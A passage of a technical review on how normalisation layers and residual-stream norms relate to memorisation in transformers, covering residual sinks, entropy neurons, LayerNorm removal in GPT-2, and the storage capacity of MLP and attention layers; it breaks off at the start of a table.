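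Batch normalisation also reduced the memorising of wrong labels, but it did not remove the irregular neurons. Doshi and colleagues applied it after the nonlinearity, where each hidden neuron has its own gain, and training gave the irregular neurons smaller gains than the periodic ones. Part of the benefit came from training on small batches, which reduced memorisation even without other regularisation. In one-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs, batch normalisation did not prevent memorisation, and the networks learned the rule and the wrong labels together.

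### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different changes to the network.

| Study | What changed | Effect on memorising | Could the next layer use differences in norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and Kim | Gain and bias removed, LayerNorm kept | Fewer wrong labels in BERT and GPT-Neo | Almost not at all, before or after |
| Xu and colleagues | Gain and bias removed, LayerNorm kept | Less overfitting on two tasks | Almost not at all, before or after |
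| Doan and colleagues, image classifiers | Batch normalisation added | More wrong labels | Yes, before and after |
| Doan and colleagues, vision transformer | LayerNorm added throughout | More wrong labels | Yes before, almost not at all after |
| Doshi and colleagues | Batch normalisation added after the nonlinearity | Fewer wrong labels in a two-layer MLP | Yes, before and after |

The results in the first four rows are compatible. Normalisation can help a network fit its training data, including the wrong labels, and a learned gain can add to this effect. Removing the gain, or normalisation altogether, would then reduce memorisation. Pre-LN models look like an exception mainly because Singhal and Kim also counted lower test accuracy as a sign of memorisation.

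The result from modular addition is the opposite, perhaps because of the task. One exact rule covers all the correct answers, and the neurons that compute it are separate from the memorising ones, so a network can reduce the output of the memorising neurons without losing accuracy on the correct examples. Image classes have no such rule, and a neuron that helps to fit a mislabelled picture may also help with unusual but correctly labelled ones. The small batches and the position of the normalisation may matter too.

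None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the norm of the MLP's input. Only the vision transformer experiment removed that norm, and it also changed the attention inputs, the gradients and the size of the signals.

The two-layer MLP in Doshi and colleagues' experiments adds to the evidence from S5 that memorising doesn't require inputs to differ in norm. Each input represents a pair of numbers, with a 1 in one position for the first number, a 1 in another for the second, and zeros everywhere else, so its norm is always √2. Without regularisation, the network memorised nearly all of its roughly 1,600 wrong labels.

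## Measurements on trained language models

In most language models, normalisation removes information about the residual stream's norm from the MLP layers' inputs, but the norm still affects other parts of the network. Researchers have measured and altered this norm in trained models, and have also removed the normalisation.

### How the residual norm grows

In GPT-2 XL, a Pre-LN model with 48 blocks, the residual norm grows by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. If an early MLP layer adds a vector and later layers do not change it, the vector's size relative to the residual stream falls over this range to about a fifth of its initial value.

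MLP outputs grow across layers at about the same rate as the stream, so later MLPs keep their influence. To increase the stream's norm by 4.5%, a block's combined update needs a norm only 4.5% as large as the stream's if it points in the same direction. If the update is perpendicular to the stream, its norm must be about 30% as large (√(1.045² − 1)), and it turns the stream by about 17 degrees.

The MLP inputs all have a standard size, so larger inputs can't explain the growth in the outputs. Random vectors of standard size also produce larger outputs in later MLP layers, at least between blocks 30 and 43, so part of the growth must come from the weights. But the norms of the MLP weight matrices do not grow at the same rate. In the first half of the network, the share of active neurons rises with depth, which may explain some of the growth there.

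The residual norm may grow because LayerNorm makes it hard to erase information. Suppose the stream is either (3, 4) or (6, 8). To erase the second entry, a layer would have to add −4 in the first case and −8 in the second, but after normalisation its input is the same in both. It is easier to add larger new vectors, which make the old ones relatively small. This is a guess, and the residual norm falls in some other language models.

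A large MLP output may also have less effect than its size suggests. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, estimated how much each input token contributes to another token's vector, before and after each part of a block. They scored the change in the ranking of these contributions as 1 minus the rank correlation, so 0 means no change. In GPT-2, the MLP layers scored 0.15 on average and the normalisation 0.38. The surrounding residual connections and normalisation also partly cancelled the MLP layers' effects. These measurements concern the mixture of tokens in a vector, so they do not show whether MLP layers use the norms of their inputs.

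### Large entries that change the size of the MLP's input

A constant entry in the residual stream can preserve information about the other entries' norm through LayerNorm. Some GPT-2 models seem to have a very large component in a fixed direction that could do this, but the idea that it does is an informal conjecture.

The evidence is better for newer models with RMSNorm. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In each, a few fixed entries of the residual stream, which they call residual sinks, were much larger than the rest for nearly every token.

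A large entry in an input vector raises the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, which shrinks the other entries. RMSNorm then multiplies the large entry by a tiny gain, so little of it reaches the next layer. In one model, most gains were close to 1, but the gain for the large entry was as low as 0.004.

If the large entry's size is a fraction r of the whole vector's norm, its gain is almost zero and the other gains are 1, the normalised vector's length is √(1 − r²) times the usual length. It is 80% of the usual length when r is 0.6, and 14% when r is 0.99. A model can therefore shorten an MLP's input by enlarging that entry of the residual stream.

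The same mechanism could let information about the norm pass through normalisation. The table shows the length of the other entries after normalisation, as a share of their usual length, assuming that the large entry is constant and its gain is zero.

| Constant entry | Other entries have norm 10 | Other entries have norm 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

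With a constant entry of 100, doubling the other entries almost doubles the length of the MLP's input, so the normalisation removes very little of the difference in length.

Qiu and colleagues did not test whether MLP layers use this information, but their experiments support a narrower claim, that models use large entries to control the size of the vectors their layers receive. They trained two-billion-parameter models with a gate after each RMSNorm. The gate multiplied the normalised entries by learned factors between 0 and 1, which reduced the largest value in the residual stream from 2,800 to 430 and the loss by 0.006. A gate that applied one common factor to the whole vector reduced the residual sinks by a similar amount but barely improved the loss.

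These gates calculate their factors from the normalised vector, so they had no direct access to the original norm. The models could still do without most of the residual sinks. This suggests that the sinks mainly set the scale of a layer's input, and that preserving norm information is at most a side effect.

Residual sinks also seem to matter little for performance. Qiu and colleagues capped every entry of the residual stream at 10 in a model whose attention gates left few extreme values other than residual sinks, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Without the gates, training broke down even with a cap of 100, but that cap also removed the extreme values at the first token that attention relies on.

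### Changing the norm or the direction

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) tested how much a trained model depends on the direction and on the magnitude of its residual vectors. They changed every token's residual vector at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 blocks and LayerNorm.

They made the two kinds of change equally large by moving each vector h the same Euclidean distance δ. A norm change multiplied h by either 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, with the sign chosen at random. A direction change kept the norm and turned h towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

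θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²))

Residual vectors in these layers typically have norms between 15 and 25. For a vector of norm 20, a change of size 5 along the vector multiplies it by 0.75 or 1.25, while a perpendicular change of the same size turns it by about 14 degrees.

The table shows the rise in loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia, where the unchanged model had a loss of 4.107. It also shows accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", which is the share of pairs where the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The unchanged model's accuracy was 89.5%.

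| Size of change | Rise in loss, norm | Rise in loss, direction | Grammar accuracy, norm | Grammar accuracy, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Direction changes raised the loss far more than norm changes did, about 40 times as much at size 1. The grammar test gave the opposite result. At size 5, norm changes reduced accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and direction changes by 1.6.

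LayerNorm can explain much of the difference in loss, because it removes a change in norm before the input reaches the attention and MLP layers. Their outputs stay the same, and only their effect on the residual stream's direction changes.

In a Pre-LN model, a change in the stream's norm reaches the MLP layers indirectly, as a smaller change in direction than a rotation of the same Euclidean distance would cause. Suppose the stream has norm 20 and the next update is perpendicular to it, with norm 6. The update turns the stream by 16.7 degrees. If the stream is first lengthened to 25, the same update turns it by only 13.5 degrees, so a later MLP layer receives a direction that is off by about 3 degrees. Rotating the stream by the same Euclidean distance of 5 instead changes its direction by about 14 degrees immediately.

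The grammar result is harder to explain. Vardhan and Teja propose that the norm encodes a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The correlation between norm and depth was only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. A probe for parts of speech also did almost as well with the vector's direction alone (81.6%) as with the whole vector (82.3%).

The difference may come partly from how the tests work. The loss depends on the probability of each word, while the grammar test depends only on which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable, so damage that affects both sentences equally cancels out. At size 5, direction changes raised the loss by 3.757 per token but altered few choices, so most of their damage may have been common to both sentences. Norm changes were increases or decreases at random. If the signs differed between the two sentences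 in a pair, the effect of the norm changes could outweigh the one-word difference that the test measures.

Vardhan and Teja then tried to trace how changes of size 5 raised the loss. They ran the unchanged model, saved the outputs of its attention layers, and inserted them into the perturbed run. This reversed 28.4% of the rise in loss from direction changes and 15.2% of the rise from norm changes. Inserting saved LayerNorm outputs instead reversed 13.7% of the rise for direction and 29.9% for norm.

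The LayerNorm repair restored the inputs of both the attention and the MLP layers in the perturbed blocks. Vardhan and Teja did not restore the MLP inputs alone, so the repair does not isolate the MLP. About 70% of the damage from norm changes remained after the repair, probably because the older contents of the residual stream were now too large or too small compared with the new updates.

In Pythia-1.4B, direction changes at size 2 raised the loss 57 times as much as norm changes, compared with 23 times in the smaller model. The ratio was 33 in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, but there the attention repair helped more with norm changes. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, norm changes instead raised the loss about five times as much as direction changes.

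Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation caused this reversal. But RMSNorm removes the overall norm just as LayerNorm does, and the size of the residual vectors could also explain it. Shortening a vector by 2 removes a tenth of it if its norm is 20, but reduces it to zero if its norm is 2 and reverses its direction if its norm is 1.5.

Vardhan and Teja give typical norms only for Pythia-410M, so changes of equal absolute size may not be comparable across the models. If TinyLlama's residual vectors are much shorter, changes meant to alter only their norms may have destroyed or reversed their directions. Making every change a fixed percentage of the vector's norm would avoid this problem.

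### MLP neurons that write norm

An MLP layer in a Pre-LN model cannot read the residual stream's overall norm directly, but it can change that norm for later layers. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that change the norm. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

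In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, maps about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. Entropy neurons write nearly all their output into these dimensions, which lengthens the residual vector without adding much to any logit. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the components that do affect the logits and makes the model less confident.

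For example, suppose the useful part of the vector has norm 30, and the neurons add a perpendicular vector of norm 40 in the ignored dimensions. The total norm rises from 30 to 50, so normalisation leaves the useful part at 60% of its previous size. If there are only two possible next tokens and the first one's logit was 5 higher, the gap shrinks to 3. The first token's probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, but it is still the more likely of the two.

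Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average value. They measured the change in loss twice, once with the final LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were similar. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, including Pythia, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

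One such neuron in GPT-2 Small limits the model's confidence when it copies repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the neuron at its average value from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

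### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If the entropy neurons work through the final LayerNorm, removing it should disable them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm's dependence on the norm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They kept the mean subtraction, gain and bias, but divided every vector by the same number instead of its own standard deviation, so differences in norm could reach the MLP layers.

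Removing every LayerNorm at once would have ruined the models, so Baroni and colleagues did it gradually during fine-tuning:

1. They replaced the standard deviation at the first MLP layer's input with its current average.
2. They trained the model for a few more steps, then did the same at the next MLP layer.
3. After the last MLP layer, they moved on to the attention inputs and finally to the LayerNorm before the logits.

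The loss also included a penalty on differences in standard deviation between tokens. The table compares the results with models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss on web text with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
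| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss only slightly on ordinary text. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, the increase over the best version with LayerNorm ranged from 0.025 for GPT-2 XL to 0.096 for GPT-2 Medium. The filter removed sequences with tokens that did not occur in the web text. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130. A few sequences caused this high average, since the median loss was 1.09, against 1.01 for the original model.

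The models did not seem to use the norm, although they now had access to it. Instead, the norms of different tokens became more equal. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual norm rises to about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The penalty encouraged this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it without the penalty. However, the weights had developed with normalised inputs, and a few hundred training steps may not be enough for a model to learn a new use for the norm.

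Removing LayerNorm stopped the entropy neurons from working, as expected. Fixing any of the three strongest at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. That model's predictions also became more confident, with average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons may not explain the whole change, because ordinary fine-tuning had also weakened them.

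### Training language models with access to the norm

Other researchers have trained language models from scratch with MLP layers that can respond to the norm. In 2025, Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

The function acts on each entry separately and uses the same learned number α for every token, so it cannot adjust to a particular vector's norm. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and β = 0, it turns (3, 4) into (0.29, 0.38) and (6, 8) into (0.54, 0.66). The outputs still differ in norm, although tanh limits very large entries. This limit matters because two image classifiers failed to train when Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept only the scaling.

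Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*SeeDNorm*, 2025) and Qiu and colleagues also tried Dynamic Tanh in language models. The next table compares the losses of these models with those of the same models using RMSNorm.

| Experiment | Model | RMSNorm | Dynamic Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 7B | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 70B | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Cai and colleagues | OLMoE-1.3B | 2.922 | 2.968 |
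| Qiu and colleagues | 2B model | 1.964 | 2.216 |

The size of the disadvantage depends on the set-up. Qiu and colleagues' network trained successfully only with a learning rate about a ninth of the one they used with RMSNorm, which may explain some of its poor result. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the starting value of α for language models and added a learned scale after the embeddings. Access to the norm did not lower the loss in any of these comparisons.

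Cai and colleagues' own method, SeeDNorm, restores norm information without giving up normalisation:

SeeDNorm(x) = (γ + α tanh(x · β)) · x / RMS(x)

Here α, β and γ are learned vectors, and x · β is a single number. Doubling x doubles x · β, so the norm can affect the gain. When Cai and colleagues replaced every RMSNorm in four language models, validation loss fell by 0.003 to 0.022.

Even this small improvement may not come from the norm, because x · β also depends on the direction of x. Qiu and colleagues' gates lowered the loss by 0.006 using only the normalised vector. To separate the effects of norm and direction, one could compute SeeDNorm's gain from the normalised vector instead of x and check whether the improvement disappears.

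These results suggest that language models have little to gain from direct access to the norm, but they are weaker evidence about memorisation. Language models usually train on most passages only once or a few times, so a better way of memorising passages might hardly change the average loss.

### Norm and memorised knowledge

An MLP layer in a normalised language model can receive information about the relative sizes of parts of the residual stream, and its output can change the stream's norm before the final normalisation. If such models memorise through scale, they must do so mainly in these two indirect ways.

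Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested how entropy neurons affect the recall of facts. They gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model could continue with the fact it had learned, copy the false claim, or give another answer. The researchers then fixed the entropy neurons at their average values and checked whether the answers changed.

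In Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, Tighidet and colleagues fixed 12 neurons. When the model had originally given the learned fact, it still did so in 99.5% of cases and switched to the false claim in 0.4%. When it had originally given some other answer, it switched to the false claim in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. They report similar shifts towards the prompt's claim in other models: 2% in Pythia-1.4B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 6.2% in Llama 3 8B.

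Even these few switches may not come from the norm. The models always chose the most probable token, and multiplying all logits by the same positive number cannot change which token that is. Llama 3's RMSNorm has no bias, so changing only the norm rescales the logits in this way, and the switches in that model must come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. In models with LayerNorm, the bias adds a fixed amount to each logit, so a change in norm could change the chosen token when the top two logits are close.

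None of these experiments compared passages memorised in training with other text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated text within the prompt, so the model could copy it without having memorised it. A direct test would compare passages that a model can recite from its training data with new passages that it predicts equally well. Using the publicly available GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, one could swap the norms of MLP inputs between tokens while keeping their directions. If the loss rose more on the recited passages, recall would depend on the norm more than ordinary prediction does. The same test on models trained with Dynamic Tanh would show whether this also happens when MLP layers have had access to the norm from the start of training.

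## How much MLPs and attention can each store

It is hard to tell how much of a model's performance on real text comes from memory. Random key-value pairs avoid this problem because a network can only memorise them, and researchers can count how much it has stored.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, designed the test with 512² such pairs, in which each key is itself a pair of integers from 1 to 512. At 9 bits per value, the test contains 2,359,296 bits in total. The score is

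bits per parameter = accuracy × total bits / number of trainable parameters

Zhong and Andreas trained a transformer with two layers and a width of 128. It gave the right value for 80.5% of the keys, storing 1.9 million bits, or 2.88 for each of its 659,584 parameters. They also trained a version in which only the embeddings and readout could change, leaving the attention and MLP layers at their random starting weights. Its accuracy was 4.5%, and it stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter. Most of the storage therefore depended on training the attention and MLP layers, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

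### Freezing one part at a time

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, the original title of *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tried to separate them. They ran the same test on a transformer of the same depth and width with gated MLPs, and compared it with three restricted versions:

- In one version, the MLP layers kept their random starting weights.
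- In another, the matrices that produce queries and keys kept theirs. The attention weights still depended on the input.
- In the last, each token attended to the others with fixed random weights, whatever the input.

| Version | Accuracy | Bits stored | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 100% | 2.36 million | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLPs | 19% | 0.45 million | 394,880 | 1.13 |
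| Frozen queries and keys | 69% | 1.63 million | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Random attention | 67% | 1.58 million | 724,736 | 2.18 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. For the version with frozen MLPs, for example, 0.19 × 2,359,296 / 394,880 is about 1.13. In the text, Dong and colleagues attribute this figure to the version with frozen queries and keys, but their table and the parameter counts show that it belongs to the one with frozen MLPs. The full model got every pair right and might have stored more if there had been more to learn, so 2.98 is only a lower bound on its capacity.

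Freezing the MLPs reduced the amount the network could store the most, but the MLPs are also the largest part of the network. The parameter counts imply that the MLPs have 395,520 parameters, half of the total, while the queries and keys have 66,048. Freezing the MLPs reduced storage by 1.91 million bits, or 4.8 bits per frozen parameter. Freezing the queries and keys reduced it by 0.73 million bits, or 11.1 bits per frozen parameter, so by this measure a query or key parameter mattered more than twice as much as an MLP parameter.

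Both figures exceed the full model's 2.98 bits per parameter, so neither can simply be the amount that the frozen weights would have held. Freezing one part must also have made the other parts less useful. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that training attention's queries and keys improves storage by more than the extra parameters can explain.

Attention can also store information when the MLPs are frozen. The frozen-MLP version, in which the attention layers, embeddings and readout were trained, stored about 340,000 bits more than Zhong and Andreas's version, in which only the embeddings and readout were trained. That is about 2.6 bits for each of the 132,096 attention parameters. This estimate is rough because the two networks had different kinds of MLP and were trained differently.

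The scores also partly reflect how fast each version learned, since all trained for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate. In larger models with tuned settings, the version with frozen queries and keys and the version with random attention both memorised every pair. That comparison did not include frozen MLPs.

Dong and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. In their introduction, they say that input-dependent attention adds very little to memorisation, but in their results section they call its contribution "non-negligible" and say that MLPs and attention "collaborate" to remember. They later changed the paper's title, dropping the claim that MLPs memorise and attention retrieves.

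### Removing parts altogether

A frozen MLP still transforms its input in a random way that other layers can use. In July 2026, researchers instead removed parts completely. They trained one-layer transformers with every combination of parts to read two tokens and give a random label for each pair, and searched for the largest number of these facts that each design could learn without error. For each number of facts, they trained 11 networks from different starting weights and counted the design as successful if at least one network learned every fact.

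| Part added | Change in the number of facts learned |
|---|---|
| MLP layer | 60% to 373% more |
| Normalisation, in networks without an MLP | 79% to 174% more |
| Normalisation, in networks with an MLP | 2% to 42% more |
| Residual path around the MLP | From 1% fewer to 34% more |
| Biases in the MLP | From 5% fewer to 22% more |
| GELU in place of ReLU | From 0.2% fewer to 13% more |

The MLP made the largest difference. But adding an MLP also adds parameters, so this does not show that MLPs store more per parameter than attention does.

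Networks with an MLP learned more facts when attention gave both tokens equal weight than when they had to learn where to attend. They learned more still when they had no attention and just added one vector for each token. Learned attention can do everything that equal weights can, so it must have been harder to train. For this task, attention seems to be needed only to combine the two tokens' vectors.

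The results also suggest that storage does not depend on normalisation. Networks with an MLP could memorise without it, though they usually learned somewhat fewer facts. If differences in norm were valuable for memorising, these networks should have learned more facts without normalisation than with it. However, the researchers switched all the normalisation layers on or off together, so normalising the MLP's input could have done some harm while the other layers helped. Some networks also reached the limit of 1,024 facts in the data, so the gain from normalisation may be larger than the table shows.

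### Storing facts by direction alone

The table leaves out one combination that did far worse than the others. Networks with normalisation and a ReLU layer, but with no biases and no residual path around the MLP, learned almost as few facts as networks without an MLP. The exact cause is unknown, but for the networks without attention it must lie in training, because the network can represent exactly the same sets of facts with or without normalisation. Normalising the MLP's input divides it by a positive number, and because a bias-free ReLU layer is homogeneous, this divides the layer's output by the same number. Normalising that output rescales it again. Neither step can change which answer scores highest, and any learned gains could equally be part of the neighbouring weight matrices.

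The same reasoning applies to a network with no attention, normalisation, biases or residual path. Over a range of sizes, this network learned about as many facts as a complete one-layer transformer. Its highest-scoring answer depends only on the direction of the MLP's input, so it cannot have used the input's norm to tell any two facts apart.

Biases would let a ReLU layer use the norm of its input. But in networks with a residual path and no normalisation, adding biases changed the number of facts stored by between −5.1% and +1.4%. This doesn't quite prove that the norm was useless, because a component shared by all the embeddings could already serve as a bias.

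The researchers also tried to write the weights of the stripped-down network by hand. Their method assigns a set of neurons to each label and chooses the input weights so that those neurons output zero for every fact with that label. Each neuron contributes to its label's score with a negative weight. Suppose label A has neurons 1 and 2, and label B has neurons 2 and 3. For a fact with label A, neurons 1 and 2 output zero, so A scores 0. If neuron 3 outputs 0.7, B scores −0.7 and A wins. If neuron 3 also outputs zero, the two labels tie and the network may fail.

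When 90% accuracy was enough, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-coded ones, but the capacity of both grew with width at nearly the same rate. When every answer had to be right, trained networks stored about 27 times as many, and the gap widened as the networks grew. Training only the output weights of the hand-coded networks reduced the gap to about 3.5-fold. Trained networks seem to work differently, identifying facts by which neurons are active rather than which are silent.

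Another hand-coded design stores the label as the size of one neuron's value. It needs one neuron for each possible first token, plus one that outputs 1 for every pair. The first token turns off all the other tokens' neurons, and the second token sets the remaining one to v, the number of the right label. Label k then scores kv − k²/2, which is highest when k = v. For v = 3, labels 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4. This design can store a label for every possible pair, although training is unlikely to find it. Only relative size matters even here, because doubling the whole input also doubles the constant neuron, so all the scores double and the answer stays the same.

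### Theories of fact-storing MLPs

Mathematical work has produced more efficient designs. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit weights for gated MLPs that store almost any set of facts. For some embeddings, the number of parameters grows with the number of facts only as fast as information theory requires. Dugan and colleagues also found that the more facts an MLP of a given size stores, the harder it is for a transformer to use them.

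*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains both results with an older model of memory. A Hebbian memory stores a key k and a value v by adding the matrix vkᵀ to its weights. Given a query z, it returns the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with z. If z matches a stored key, that key's value gets a large coefficient, but values with similar keys also contribute, which adds error to the result.

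A gated layer can reduce this leakage by multiplying two linear maps of its input. If both maps are random and the layer has enough neurons, each value is weighted by approximately the square of the dot product. For random directions in 128 dimensions, squaring reduces the typical cosine from about 0.09 to about 0.008, so each unrelated fact interferes much less.

For evenly spread keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer's lead over every other answer is at least

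1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the width and C a constant. The lead stays positive if the number of parameters, which is proportional to md, grows in proportion to F log F. No design can do better than this rate, since picking one of F values takes log₂ F bits.

This construction's answer also doesn't depend on the norm of its input. Doubling the query multiplies every squared dot product by 4, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. An MLP can therefore store facts at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, using only the direction of its input.

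Inside a transformer, an MLP needs more than a slight lead to recall a fact, because attention mixes some of the surrounding tokens into the query and the MLP never receives the exact key. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing keys among irrelevant tokens. An MLP that stored every fact correctly still failed in the transformer until its smallest lead was well above zero. Storing more facts in an MLP reduces the lead, which explains the trade-off that Dugan and colleagues found.

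The theory does not yet explain trained MLPs. Garcia and colleagues' best construction needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same facts, though inside a transformer block it needs at most 3 times as many. Their analysis also covers only one layer.

The paper's title refers to a further theorem that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for correlations between its neurons. The only condition is that the neurons' values vary independently enough for the correction to exist. The proof does not depend on what the MLP computes. An MLP that adds numbers by a general rule could meet the condition as well as one that stores a list of facts, so the theorem is not evidence that MLPs mainly store facts.

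### Memorising without MLP layers

Attention layers can also memorise on their own. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, proved that one attention layer can fit at least H(r − 1) + 1 examples, where H is the number of heads and r is the smaller of the context length and the size of each head. The proof assumes that the context is shorter than the network's width and the input vectors are sufficiently independent. Each head fits a different group of examples. This works because softmax can put nearly all its weight on one token, which keeps a head from interfering with the examples that other heads fit.

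Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, removed the limit on context length and raised the bound to the number of heads times the head size, plus the width. With 12 heads of size 64, a width of 768 and a context of 512 tokens, the older result guarantees that the layer can memorise 757 examples, and the newer one guarantees 1,536. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,536 examples amount to only about 24,000 bits, or 0.01 bits per parameter in a layer with roughly 2.4 million parameters. Their trained networks memorised more than the bound guarantees.

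They also compared attention-only networks with networks that had one attention head and an MLP, using the same number of parameters for both. The attention-only networks memorised more. Dana and colleagues attribute this to MLPs being harder to train. They still conclude that MLPs have the greater capacity once training difficulties are set aside, which may be true but is the opposite of what their experiment found.

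The most extensive evidence comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained language models on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, nearly all of them random. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. Models without MLP layers stored nearly as much. After only 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per parameter, 1.3 times as much as models with gated MLPs.

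In a standard transformer block of width d, the attention layer has about 4d² parameters and the MLP about 8d². If each parameter stores about the same amount of information, the MLP would hold about two thirds of what the block stores, even if it isn't specially suited to memory.

The measured capacities in the table vary a good deal between set-ups. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random sequences, and Song and Ye trained very small transformers on random answers.

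| Experiment | What the network memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.78 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | About 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | About 2 |
| Zhong and Andreas | Random pairs | 2.88 |
| Dong and colleagues | Random pairs | At least 2.98 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5–3.6 |

Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the best weights. Higher numerical precision raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The lowest and highest values differ by more than a factor of four, so comparing MLPs with attention is informative only when both figures come from the same experiment.

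### Capacity and use

Even if MLPs can store more than attention, they need not use that capacity mainly for storage. The MLP layers in Dong and colleagues' random-attention model, which store random pairs in a memorisation task, can also learn to compute sums. The model trained on 50,000 examples of ten-digit addition and scored 100% on 4,000 unseen sums. There are about 10²⁰ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers, so it could not have looked up the answers. It also scored 100% on addition modulo 599, though Dong and colleagues don't specify whether those test sums were unseen. The model's fixed attention only combines the tokens' vectors in constant proportions, so most of the nonlinear computation, such as carrying digits, must happen in the MLP layers.

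Storage capacity is also a poor guide to how well a model predicts language. The model with random attention stored almost as many bits per parameter as the one with frozen queries and keys (2.18 and 2.25), but its loss on educational web text was much higher (4.08 and 3.16). The full model's loss was 3.05.

Zhong and Andreas's experiments on addition modulo 199 show the distinction most clearly, because the attention and MLP layers kept their random starting weights throughout. When only the readout was trained, the network correctly answered 47.9% of the training sums and 0.4% of the unseen ones, the latter being about chance. Training only the embeddings gave 68.3% and 1.2%. Training both the token embeddings and the readout gave 100% on both sets. Untrained MLPs of the same design therefore supported memorising in the first two cases and a general rule in the third, depending on which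 of the surrounding weights were trained.

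## Locating stored facts and passages in trained language models

To find where a trained language model stores a fact or passage, researchers look for the parts of the model needed to produce it. A model recalls a fact when it completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", and it may be able to express that fact in many wordings. It recalls a passage when it continues a training document word for word. The evidence about MLP layers differs between facts and passages.

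### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the MLP formula W₂ σ(W₁ y) has the form of a lookup. Each row of W₁ is a "key", and the matching column of W₂ is its "value". Each neuron compares the input with its key to get a coefficient. The layer multiplies each value by its neuron's coefficient and adds up the results.

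The table shows a lookup with three ReLU neurons and the input (1, 1). To keep the example short, each value directly lists scores for the next words "while", "day" and "year".

| Neuron | Key | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
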